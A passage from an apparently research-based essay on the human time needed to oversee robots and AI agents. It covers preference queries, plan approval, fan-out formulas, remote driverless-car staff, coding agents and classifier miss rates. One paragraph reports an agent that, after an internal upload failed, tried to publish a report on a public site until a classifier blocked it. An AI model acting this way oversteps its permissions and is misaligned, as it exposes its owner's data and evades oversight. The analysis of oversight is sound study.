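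Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use regret to choose which robot paths a user compares. They tried 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and found that many led to nearly the same driving. If the robot asks a question to distinguish between such weights, it learns something about its user but nothing that affects how it should drive. Their robot instead shows the two paths for which a wrong choice would be worst. Such paths usually look quite different, which also makes the questions easier to answer. In simulations, the robot learned the right behaviour from fewer answers than with a competing method.

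### Permission for side effects

People often care more about what else a robot changes while doing its job than about how it does the job. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot with a list of features of its surroundings, such as the state of each door and carpet. The robot starts with permission to change some of them and a ban on ever changing others. It treats the rest as forbidden until its owner permits it to change them.

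The robot begins by working out which permissions could matter. In one example, it has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. The alternatives involve opening a door, with or without moving one of two boxes out of the way. The building also has a third box and another door, but no sensible route would disturb them whatever the owner allowed, so the robot never asks about them.

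The robot then chooses a question by minimax regret, assuming it may interrupt its owner only once. Suppose its safe route takes 20 minutes, but it would need only 10 with permission to cross the carpet, or 15 with permission to open the door. If it asks about the carpet and she refuses, it may have missed the chance to save 5 minutes by using the door. If it asks about the door and she refuses, it may have missed the chance to save 10 by crossing the carpet, so it should ask about the carpet. Asking only about a box would be pointless, since moving the box helps only if the robot may also open the door.

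Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets. Their program always found the question with the lowest maximum regret. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing questions was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, how it chose made little difference.

A badly chosen question can't make this robot less safe. Without permission, it keeps to the slow route, so the worst outcome is lost time. This is a big advantage over methods in which the robot acts on its best guess about what people want. But the guarantee covers only the features listed as ones the owner may object to changing. An open door might let the cat escape, but the robot will take that into account only if open doors are on the list. The guarantee also depends on the robot correctly predicting which features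 each action will change.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) extends the approach to cases where the robot starts without a policy it knows to be safe. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one. If the owner learns that the task can't be done within her limits, she can decide whether to relax one of them.

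### Judging behaviour before it happens

People can also judge behaviour that the agent has only imagined. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduces a method called ReQueST, which generates possible sequences of behaviour and asks a person to rate them. The ratings train a reward model, and the agent acts only after that. In the comparison of clips described earlier, by contrast, the agent has already done whatever the person is judging. ReQueST generates four kinds of behaviour:

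- behaviour about which the reward model is most uncertain, so that a rating is likely to change its predictions
- behaviour to which the model gives a high reward, in case the model is wrong and the agent would exploit the error
- behaviour to which the model gives a low reward, so that people can rate dangerous situations without anyone causing them
- behaviour unlike anything the person has rated so far.

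The second kind is a good use of a person's time because a reward model's most damaging mistakes are those that give high reward to bad behaviour, which a trained agent will seek out. In the original experiments, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the methods it was compared with, and its reward models still worked when the agent started from different situations.

To imagine behaviour realistically, the agent needs a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports a test with real people in which the agent learned such a model from recordings of human behaviour. The resulting agent caused about a tenth as many unsafe events as ordinary trial-and-error learning typically would. People could teach it what was unsafe without writing a definition, as long as they could recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe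 situations.

The remaining unsafe events can include those that people cause while making the recordings. If people can avoid danger while recording, or if they record work they were doing anyway, there could be almost no additional unsafe events. People spend time on both the recordings and the ratings, and both count towards the set-up time F. For a complicated environment, the recordings could easily take more time than the ratings. A real robot would also need a more accurate model than these simulated environments required, because people can't object to a danger that the imagined behaviour doesn't show.

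### Clarifying questions and plans for software agents

A software agent can ask its questions in ordinary language. Suppose Alice tells an assistant to book her a cheap flight and doesn't mention red-eyes. The assistant finds a daytime flight for $200 and a red-eye for $180, and thinks there's a 50% chance she would pay $50 to avoid a red-eye. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is the daytime flight, which costs $200. If it asks, it can book the red-eye whenever she doesn't mind, so the average cost is $190. The question is worth $10, which easily justifies a few seconds of her time. If the red-eye cost $199, the same question would be worth only 50 cents.

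The calculation is easier than identifying what to ask about. An assistant working from a written request has no fixed list of features, so it has to recognize that overnight travel might matter to her. Overman and Bayati's agents learned when to ask, but their experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate or how carefully they would answer.

An agent can also write out a plan and ask the user to approve or change it before acting, so that one review covers many actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied how people's involvement in planning and in execution affected their trust and the results. In the experiment, 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent planned each task, then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment.

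In the experiment, the agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily misjudged whether to trust an agent when its plan only looked plausible. This is a serious problem for oversight done in advance, since a reviewer who approves a convincing but faulty plan also approves every step that follows from it. A review at the start may also not be enough, because the good results depended partly on people's involvement later.

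Users seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and users see it while they are still thinking about the task.

These rates don't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm. Users may reject a plan because it is too complicated, misses a requirement or uses a tool they dislike. Anthropic doesn't report their reasons or how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm. If five plans in every 100 were harmful, the 39 rejections could include all five or none. A user may also reject a plan to have it revised, and the revision could contain the same danger.

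The two rates also apply to different numbers of decisions. In a session with one plan and 50 permission requests, users would reject an average of 0.39 plans and refuse 1.5 requests at these rates. They could therefore stop more individual actions than plans, even though they refuse a much smaller share of requests.

Some harmful actions aren't in the plan. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the auto-mode classifier blocked the attempt. A careful reviewer would have been right to approve a plan for the internal upload.

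## One person overseeing many agents

Questions and plans settled in advance don't cover every situation, so someone usually has to be available while an agent runs. If the agent rarely needs help, that person can oversee other agents too. The number of agents one person can oversee at an acceptable level of performance is called the fan-out.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. While one robot works alone, the operator can help as many others as will fit into its neglect time. Counting the first robot as well gives

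$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an agent works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the person can help 19 other agents in the meantime, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can oversee) is 20.

The formula for human time gives the same answer. Each agent needs a minute of help three times an hour, which takes 5% of one person's time, so 20 agents take all of it. That leaves no time for breaks or for requests that take longer than usual.

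Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or giving an operator too many robots and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. The first method can mislead if the task has no work for more robots, even though the operator could manage them. In a search for two targets, a third robot adds nothing, however little help it needs.

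The formula assumes that the robots are identical and work independently. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) assess a mixed team by checking whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose an operator spends half their time helping ten of the agents above, then adds an eleventh that needs 25 minutes of help at a stretch. The other ten could all stop working before the operator has finished helping the eleventh.

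### When several agents need help at once

Twenty agents would keep one person fully occupied only if they took turns. In practice, two may ask for help in the same minute and none in the next. The table shows what happens on average if working times and helping times vary randomly around 19 minutes and one minute, and the person helps one agent at a time. (These are calculations from a standard queueing model, not measurements.)

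| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.7 minutes | 9.2 |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 minutes | 13.2 |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 minutes | 16.5 |

With 20 agents, each one waits about three minutes for one minute of help, even though the person is idle 13% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit this person to about 15 agents.

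The estimate of one minute of help may also be too low. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving it instructions. They think understanding the situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. If the person in the example needs an extra minute each time to work out what has happened, interaction time doubles and fan-out falls from 20 to about 10.

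Choosing a robot also takes longer when there are more to choose from. Software can rank the robots by how much they need help, but it may keep sending the operator to one that would be better abandoned, such as a robot with a broken wheel. An operator who doesn't know why the software picked a robot may also take longer to understand the problem.

### Problems that the operator doesn't notice

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

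$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

The time an agent spends waiting includes time in the queue and time during which the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. An experiment measured both with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions, using one of four versions of the planning software.

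Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, and made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The same reductions would cut the 20 agents in the example to between about 7 and 13.

More help from the software wasn't always better. One version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and even this reduced the predicted fan-out by 36%.

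Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The formula also counts a minute a drone spends waiting the same as a minute the operator spends working. This makes sense for a drone flying into danger but is too pessimistic for an agent that can pause safely, since the operator can use that minute to help another agent.

The robots in ThriftyDAgger's three-robot study could pause in this way, but together they took up 58% of participants' time, so one person could have handled about five at most.

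### Ten supervisors for a hundred robots

A company with a large fleet of robots can have a pool of supervisors and send each one wherever they are most useful. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to do this while the robots are still learning. All the robots use the same policy, so a correction to one can improve the whole fleet.

At each step, the program works as follows:

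1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. It leaves a supervisor with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, because switching too soon wastes effort. After that, the supervisor stays only if the robot still has a high priority.
3. It sends each free supervisor to the unassisted robot with the highest score. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free.

Hoque and colleagues' own scoring rule gives priority to stuck robots, then to robots that are unsure what to do, then to robots likely to get stuck. For an initial period, the program leaves stuck robots where they are, because a new policy fails so often that supervisors would otherwise spend their time resetting robots instead of teaching them.

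The researchers compare scoring rules by their return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\sum_t R_t}{1 + \sum_t h_t}\right]$$

N is the number of robots and M the number of supervisors. R_t is the reward the whole fleet earns at step t, such as the number of tasks completed, and h_t is the number of supervisors helping a robot at that step. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks. If h_t adds up to 200 over all steps, the return is 0.1 × 600/201, or about 0.30. If it adds up to 100, the return is about 0.59.

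In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, Hoque and colleagues' rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. The supervisors were fully trained software agents, not people. They always knew what was happening and could move between robots with no delay, so the simulations leave out the context-switching that Olsen and Goodrich consider the main limit on fan-out.

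The new rule's advantage was also much smaller on other measures. The researchers tested the trained robots for another 10,000 steps without corrections, with supervisors only resetting robots that got stuck. On the two-legged task, robots trained with the new rule succeeded 771 times, compared with 746 for robots whose supervisors had been assigned at random. Random assignment did better on the cube task, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. The new rule was clearly better only on the four-legged task, with 257 successes against 207.

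In a test with two of the researchers supervising four physical robot arms, the new rule did slightly better. Here the robots' uncertainty was a less reliable sign that they needed help. People sometimes choose arbitrarily between two equally good actions, and a robot that learns from them may be unsure which one to take, even though either would work.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors in the simulations. On the walking tasks, one supervisor for 100 robots spent all their time resetting robots, which failed faster than one person could reset them. The return was highest with ten supervisors, and raising the number from 25 to 50 made little difference.

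The return on human effort is less useful for deciding how many people to employ, because it counts only the time supervisors spend helping. If a company doubled its staff and the new people sat idle, M would double while the reward and the hours of help stayed the same. The measure would therefore roughly double, although the company would be paying twice as many people for the same work.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

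Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet had 3,000 vehicles, so there was about one worker for every 43. The workers don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it needs information, and its software can reject the answer.

Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that Waymo says its staff have never driven the cars remotely on US roads. Some can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo says this has happened only in training.

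The ratio of 43 doesn't show how many cars one person can handle. The 3,000 vehicles include any that were parked, charging or under repair. If half were in service, there would be about 21 per person on duty. Waymo also needs enough staff for busy periods, so some may have little to do at other times. The 70 people on duty include the team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, but not the people who clean, repair or retrieve the cars or update the maps.

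Waymo's figures give an estimate of about 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, spread over 400,000 rides. Covering those hours would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

This takes much less human time than driving would, but it depends on requests being spread out. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and 700 cars asked for help in the same minute, 70 people spending a minute on each would take ten minutes to answer them all. A car that can wait safely may only delay its passengers, but one stopped at a junction could also block an ambulance.

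Companies are harder to compare. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the office's questions to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. None would disclose how often people help their vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate neglect time for these fleets.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its remote staff give advice only when a truck requests it. If nobody answers, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This makes a missed request less dangerous, but someone may then have to get the truck moving again. Aurora didn't answer the senator's question about how many vehicles each person supports. Its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, which could make them less reliable, given how attention declines over a session.

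Tesla gives its remote staff more control than the others. They can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which occupies one person for as long as it lasts. Tesla also started its robotaxi service in 2025 with safety monitors inside the cars, and later began removing them. Each monitor watches one car continuously, however good the software is. Removing the monitors immediately improves the ratio of on-board staff to cars, but it saves human time only if Tesla doesn't replace them with people watching remotely.

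### Several coding agents at once

Software agents seem well suited to a high fan-out. A coding agent that needs an answer can usually stop and wait without harming anything, and its user can work with another one in the meantime. But there is less evidence about how many agents one developer can oversee than about how many robots one operator can. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that little research has examined how people oversee agents in their everyday work, and their own interviews weren't designed to measure fan-out.

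Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about research on coding agents, that the main limit on these agents' usefulness is shifting from whether they can do a task to whether people can direct and check them. They cite a 2025 survey in which nearly half of the developers who used AI coding tools didn't trust the output, and two-thirds said half-finished solutions led to more debugging.

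Checking an agent's work counts as interaction time, so it lowers fan-out. If an agent works for 50 minutes and its user then spends ten minutes checking the result, the fan-out is 6. A better agent might work for 110 minutes, but if it produces twice as much code and the check takes 20 minutes, the fan-out is only 6.5. Longer unattended runs therefore save little of the user's attention if checking time grows at the same rate.

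Wang and colleagues give reasons to expect checking agents' work to take a long time. On a standard set of programming problems, agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions. Automated tests can save time, but if the agent also wrote the tests, the user has to check that they test the right thing.

Coding agents may not be independent either. If two of them change the same program, each change can work on its own but fail when combined with the other. The user then has to understand both changes to fix the problem, so adding a second agent increases the interaction time for the first, an effect the basic formula leaves out.

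Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 software agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform. The figure doesn't show how closely anyone watched the agents, how many were working acceptably or how many harmful actions went unnoticed, so dividing it by the number of staff wouldn't give the fan-out.

### Why a high ratio may not mean cheap oversight

A company with one operator for every 20 robots may have very reliable robots, or it may accept worse performance. Crandall and colleagues point out that a lower performance standard allows a longer neglect time. For example, a delivery robot might work for nine minutes before it starts to get in pedestrians' way, and for 19 minutes before it gets completely stuck. If it needs a minute of help each time, the fan-out is 10 by the first standard and 20 by the second. The second standard lets the same operator oversee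 twice as many of the same robots, but each robot is in pedestrians' way for ten minutes before it gets help.

Slower robots can also have a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that needs new instructions whenever it reaches an obstacle. If it drives at half the speed, it takes twice as long to get there, so its neglect time doubles. Its operator can then look after about twice as many robots, but each one covers half the distance, so the total amount of work hardly changes.

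The ratio may leave out other people's work. If one operator answers requests from the 20 robots while two technicians collect and repair the robots, there are fewer than seven robots per person. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming as a form of interaction, since a robot may run well on its own only because engineers spend a lot of time on it between runs. Some of that work belongs in the set-up time F, but engineers who have to fix the robots every week are providing continuing oversight.

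A low ratio of robots to people can be misleading too. A company with five robots may need someone available all night even if that person could handle 20. Its ratio would rise as it bought more robots, with no change in how much help each one needs.

The staffing ratio also doesn't show how good the help is. The senator's report describes a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus that had its stop sign extended. US investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestions, but this one didn't.

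## The argument that oversight cost limits scale

When a company doubles its fleet of robots, the requests for help roughly double too, unless each robot starts to need less of it. This suggests that very large numbers of agents will be affordable only if people do most of the overseeing before the agents start work. The argument has four premises:

1. The human time that continuing oversight needs grows with the agents' running time.
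2. The attention people give each action can't fall far without more harm getting through.
3. Agents' activity can grow faster than the supply of competent overseers.
4. The cost of front-loaded methods doesn't grow with running time.

Wide deployment must therefore rest mainly on front-loaded methods.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. It also assumes that questions and specifications settled in advance prevent enough harm, and that agents will be widely deployed. If these methods don't prevent enough harm, the sensible response to the cost of oversight might be to run fewer agents.

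### Agents that ask less over time

Premise 1 is plainly true when a person watches an agent, but it may be false when the agent asks for help and remembers the answers. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out the conditions under which such an agent could become nearly self-sufficient.

At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Some actions risk a catastrophe, which here means any harm that nobody can repair. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened so far, the chance of getting through all T steps is

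$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

The agent has to do almost as well as the mentor on this measure, with the gap shrinking to zero as runs get longer. The share of steps on which it asks the mentor also has to shrink. It never observes μₜ, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

In general, no agent can do both. Suppose, using numbers invented to fit the structure of the proof, that a run has a million steps and that the situations fall into 10,000 groups, where the right action in one group reveals nothing about the right action in another. A wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 100 questions knows what to do in at most 1% of the groups. If it guesses wrong half the time in the rest, it makes about 495,000 wrong choices, and its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million. The mentor would certainly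 avoid one. Asking once per group would solve this example, but in the proof the number of groups grows with the length of the run and remains larger than the number of questions.

The agent can succeed if answers carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies that the mentor might be following, and works as follows:

1. It picks a candidate, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and sees what action that candidate would take.
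2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If the two situations are close enough, it acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what she would do.
3. It also asks at random from time to time, to find out which candidates are wrong.

Small risks add up over a long run, so the agent has to demand closer matches when the run is longer, and this takes more questions. But the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. In a sequel, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the bound on the number of questions to the order of

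$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. They also show that the agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even where some mistakes are permanent.

The table shows what this bound implies without its constants, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't predict how often a real agent would ask.

| Measurements (n) | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | How much longer the run must be to halve that share |
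|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4.2 million times |

With ten measurements, the saving comes too slowly to matter to anyone employing overseers. A robot's camera supplies thousands of numbers, though a good summary of them might need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of measurements, is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

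The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
- The mentor is safe, since the agent only learns to be about as safe as she is.
- Her policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. In practice it would need a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

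An agent can also decide when to ask by checking whether its models of the mentor disagree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent keeps the most plausible models of what the mentor would do and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives a 70% chance that the mentor turns left and a 30% chance that she turns right, and another gives 50% to each, the agent turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks 20% of the time. The probability of asking falls toward zero as the models come to agree.

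Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. That is about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps didn't call for one. Unlike Plaut's mentor, this one may change her behaviour over time, but one of the imitator's models has to describe her policy, including the change, a condition the simulation met by design.

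Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a related result for an agent that can eventually do better than its mentor. The agent plans for the worst case among the most likely models of the world and defers to the mentor when she might do much better. If one of its models is true, the chance that it defers approaches zero. However, running the agent exactly is intractable in general.

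Premise 1 therefore doesn't always hold, at least in theory, because human time can grow more slowly than running time. But all these results measure the number of questions, and a mentor who has to answer at once must be available even when no questions come. Her time falls with the number of questions if she can do other work while she waits, but the company pays for the whole shift if she has to sit at a control desk.

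### Less attention and more missed harm

The evidence on attention doesn't support Premise 2 as a general rule. In Anthropic's tester experiment, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the people who had to approve each command, so relying on the classifier instead would have taken less human attention and missed fewer dangerous commands.

The premise holds up better when selective requests are compared with an attentive overseer. In the simulated ring task described earlier, the robot failed more often in training when it decided for itself when to ask for help than when a supervisor watched it. Selective requests save the supervisor's attention but miss cases where the robot doesn't recognise that it needs help.

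An agent can also stop without calling anyone. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes instructions that tell a software agent to quit in certain situations, such as when it can't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions or needs more information to act safely. Quitting needs no overseer at that moment, but someone may have to finish the job. The instruction is also hard to calibrate. Almost any action could have some bad consequence, so an agent that took the instruction literally would hardly ever start work, while an overconfident agent would never quit.

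Asking a mentor what she would do can be safer than having her watch the agent because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself. For example, someone who wouldn't run an unfamiliar script on a live database might still approve an agent's request to run it because the request looks routine.

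Whatever the screening method, the miss rate has to fall as agents do more work if harm is to stay constant. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a month and a classifier misses 11% of them, so 110 get through. If the agents do ten times as much work and nothing else changes, 1,100 get through. To hold the number at 110, the miss rate would have to fall to 1.1%. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the added risk over an entire run has to shrink as the run gets longer.

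### The supply of overseers

A company can start another copy of a software agent in seconds, but training a person to check its work can take years. Suppose, with invented rates, that agents' total running time doubles every year while the number of competent overseers grows by 10%. After five years there is 32 times as much running time and 1.6 times as many overseers, so overseers can give each hour about a twentieth of the attention they could before.

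Mitchell and colleagues expect experienced people to lose their skills through long use of agents, which could shrink the supply of overseers. Beginners who rely on agents from the start may never acquire those skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers use people's judgements to train models, careless approvals could lead later agents to treat bad actions as acceptable.

Premise 3 is only that agents' activity *can* outgrow the supply of overseers, which seems right. But owners choose how much that activity grows, and a hospital that can't find enough people to oversee its robots can buy fewer robots. The premise matters most where the agents' owner doesn't suffer the consequences of their mistakes, because then a shortage of overseers won't slow deployment. Automated checkers can also take over part of the work, and then the scarce people are those who can tell whether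 the checkers are any good.

### When the set-up goes out of date

Premise 4 is true of a robot that does the same job in the same place for someone whose wishes never change. Otherwise, people have to repeat some of the set-up. For example, the agent in Liampas's experiments needed new answers when it encountered features it had never seen.

Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result is also a problem for settling questions in advance, because it holds even when the agent knows every situation it will face but can ask about only a few of them. Asking in advance works only to the extent that the answers generalise from one situation to another. When they don't, a fixed number of questions will be too few for a long enough run, whether the agent asks them all on the first day or spreads them out.

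People's wishes also change. An owner who gets a puppy may no longer want the robot to leave doors open, which would make her old answer about doors misleading. A misleading answer is worse than no answer, because the robot has no reason to ask again. Someone has to notice the change and tell the robot, which takes time beyond the original set-up.

Whether the cost grows with running time depends on what makes the set-up go out of date. A warehouse that changes its stock every month needs a new set-up each month, but the same one can serve every robot there, so the cost grows over time but not with the number of robots. If each robot works in a different home, the cost does grow with the number of robots, because each home presents situations that the set-up didn't anticipate.

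### Checking that moves elsewhere

Even when a set-up lasts, the human time it appears to save may be spent elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that reduced supervision moves the work of checking instead of removing it. Before the agent runs, someone has to decide what it may touch and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system has to keep records that would reveal a problem in time for someone to step in. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage.

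An agent is worth more when nobody has to watch it, but its owner then depends more on the controls that replace watching. One study calls this the reduced-supervision paradox. It examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents to see how well developers describe those controls. Forty clearly explained which tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly explained how the system recorded its actions. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action. Another 40 described such checks partially, often without specifying when the review happens. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects.

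The audit covers only public documents, so the systems may have controls that their developers don't describe there. One person did the main coding. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so the sample isn't representative. Their argument makes it plausible that checking moves, but they didn't measure anyone's time, so we can't tell whether the total time spent checking rises or falls.

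Checking at the end also has a disadvantage that isn't measured in hours, because the agent can do harm before the check. Reviewing a code change before it joins the main program works well if the only risk is in the code, but it is too late if the agent has already exposed a password while running its tests.

### Ten robots for a thousand hours

Suppose a company runs ten robots for 1,000 hours each, or 10,000 robot-hours. The first section's formula for human time gives the following results, all from invented inputs.

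| Method | Calculation | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant watching, one person per robot | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Two requests per robot-hour, three minutes each | 10,000 × 2 × 0.05 | 1,000 |
| A 40-hour set-up, then one such request per 50 robot-hours | 40 + 200 × 0.05 | 50 |
| The same, but with the set-up repeated every 100 robot-hours | 100 × 40 + 200 × 0.05 | 4,010 |

A set-up that lasts takes a twentieth of the time that requests on demand take. One that goes out of date every 100 robot-hours takes four times as long as the requests. The break-even point is where the set-up lasts for S robot-hours and

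$$S = \frac{F}{(r_1 - r_2)(L + d)} = \frac{40}{(2 - 0.02) \times 0.05} \approx 404$$

Here F is the set-up time, r₁ and r₂ are the requests per robot-hour without and with the set-up, and L + d is the time each request takes, including switching. The set-up saves time compared with requests on demand if it lasts longer than about 404 robot-hours, and compared with constant watching if it lasts longer than about 40 robot-hours.

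People rarely need to redo the whole set-up. If a tenth of it goes out of date every 100 robot-hours and they redo only that part, the total is about 446 hours. This takes less time than handling requests on demand as long as less than about 24% of the set-up needs redoing each time.

The 1,000-hour figure for requests is also optimistic. Ten robots that each make two three-minute requests an hour would keep one person busy for all 60 minutes of every hour, so the robots would often have to wait. Keeping staff busy no more than 70% of the time would take about 1,430 staffed hours.

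Checking results after the run would also narrow the gap, by adding human time to the lasting set-up. If someone spends one minute checking the results of each robot-hour, this adds 167 hours and raises the total from 50 hours to 217. That would still be far less time than requests on demand take.

### When the dearer method is worth it

These totals don't measure how much harm each method prevents. Suppose the robots would take 100 harmful actions if nobody oversaw them. Watching lets 5 of these through, requests on demand 15, and the lasting set-up 30. We can express the harm from each action in human hours, such as the hours needed to earn the money for repairs, and add these hours to those spent on oversight.

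| Method | Human hours | Misses | Total if a miss costs 10 hours | Total if it costs 100 hours | Total if it costs 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10,000 | 5 | 10,050 | 10,500 | **20,000** |
| Requests on demand | 1,000 | 15 | 1,150 | **2,500** | 31,000 |
| Lasting set-up | 50 | 30 | **350** | 3,050 | 60,050 |

If the loss from a miss is worth less than about 43 minutes of labor, overseeing the robots isn't worthwhile. Above that, the set-up is the best of the three methods until the loss reaches about 63 hours. Requests on demand are then best up to 900 hours, and watching is best beyond that. At $30 an hour, 63 hours is about $1,900 and 900 hours is $27,000. The loss from a broken vase is usually below $1,900, and the loss from a serious injury is far above $27,000.

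The ranking depends on the miss rates, and the miss rate for watching is the easiest to underestimate. If bored watchers let 20 harmful actions through instead of 5, watching is worse than requests on demand however many hours avoiding a miss is worth, since it takes ten times as long and prevents less harm. The same is true of the 4,010-hour repeated set-up if it still lets 30 through. If keeping it up to date reduces its misses to 10, it becomes the best of these options when avoiding a miss is worth between about 600 and 1,200 hours.

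An agent that knows the penalty for failure can decide for itself whether to risk failing or ask for a demonstration. When Rigter and colleagues raised the penalty for a failed block-pushing attempt from 3 units to 7 and kept the penalty for a demonstration at 1, their robot asked for an average of 421 demonstrations instead of 281.

### Combining methods

A company can also combine these methods, using the set-up to remove routine questions so that people can spend their time on unusual ones. Suppose the ten robots get the 40-hour set-up and then ask for help once every five hours instead of once every 50. This takes 140 human hours. If the combination also reduces the misses to 15, it is better than requests on demand however much avoiding a miss is worth, and better than the set-up alone if avoiding a miss is worth more than six human hours. Watching would be worthwhile only if avoiding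 a miss were worth more than about 990 hours.

Some evidence suggests that such combinations work. ThriftyDAgger, the robot-gated method described earlier, begins with recorded demonstrations and then asks for corrections. Rigter and colleagues added a ready-made controller that could complete about 70% of the block-pushing attempts. The average total cost fell from 820 units to 746, and the number of demonstrations from 332 to 197. In simulated navigation, however, a ready-made controller raised the cost from 366 to 433. This controller moved differently from the human demonstrator, which probably made the robot slower to learn.

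Their test with a real robot suggests that saving some demonstrations for when the robot asks can reduce failures. Both versions of the robot received 142 demonstrations. The one that got them all at the start then failed about 75 times, and the one that chose when to ask failed about 60 times. These counts follow from the reported costs. Each version had only one run, so the difference could be partly luck.

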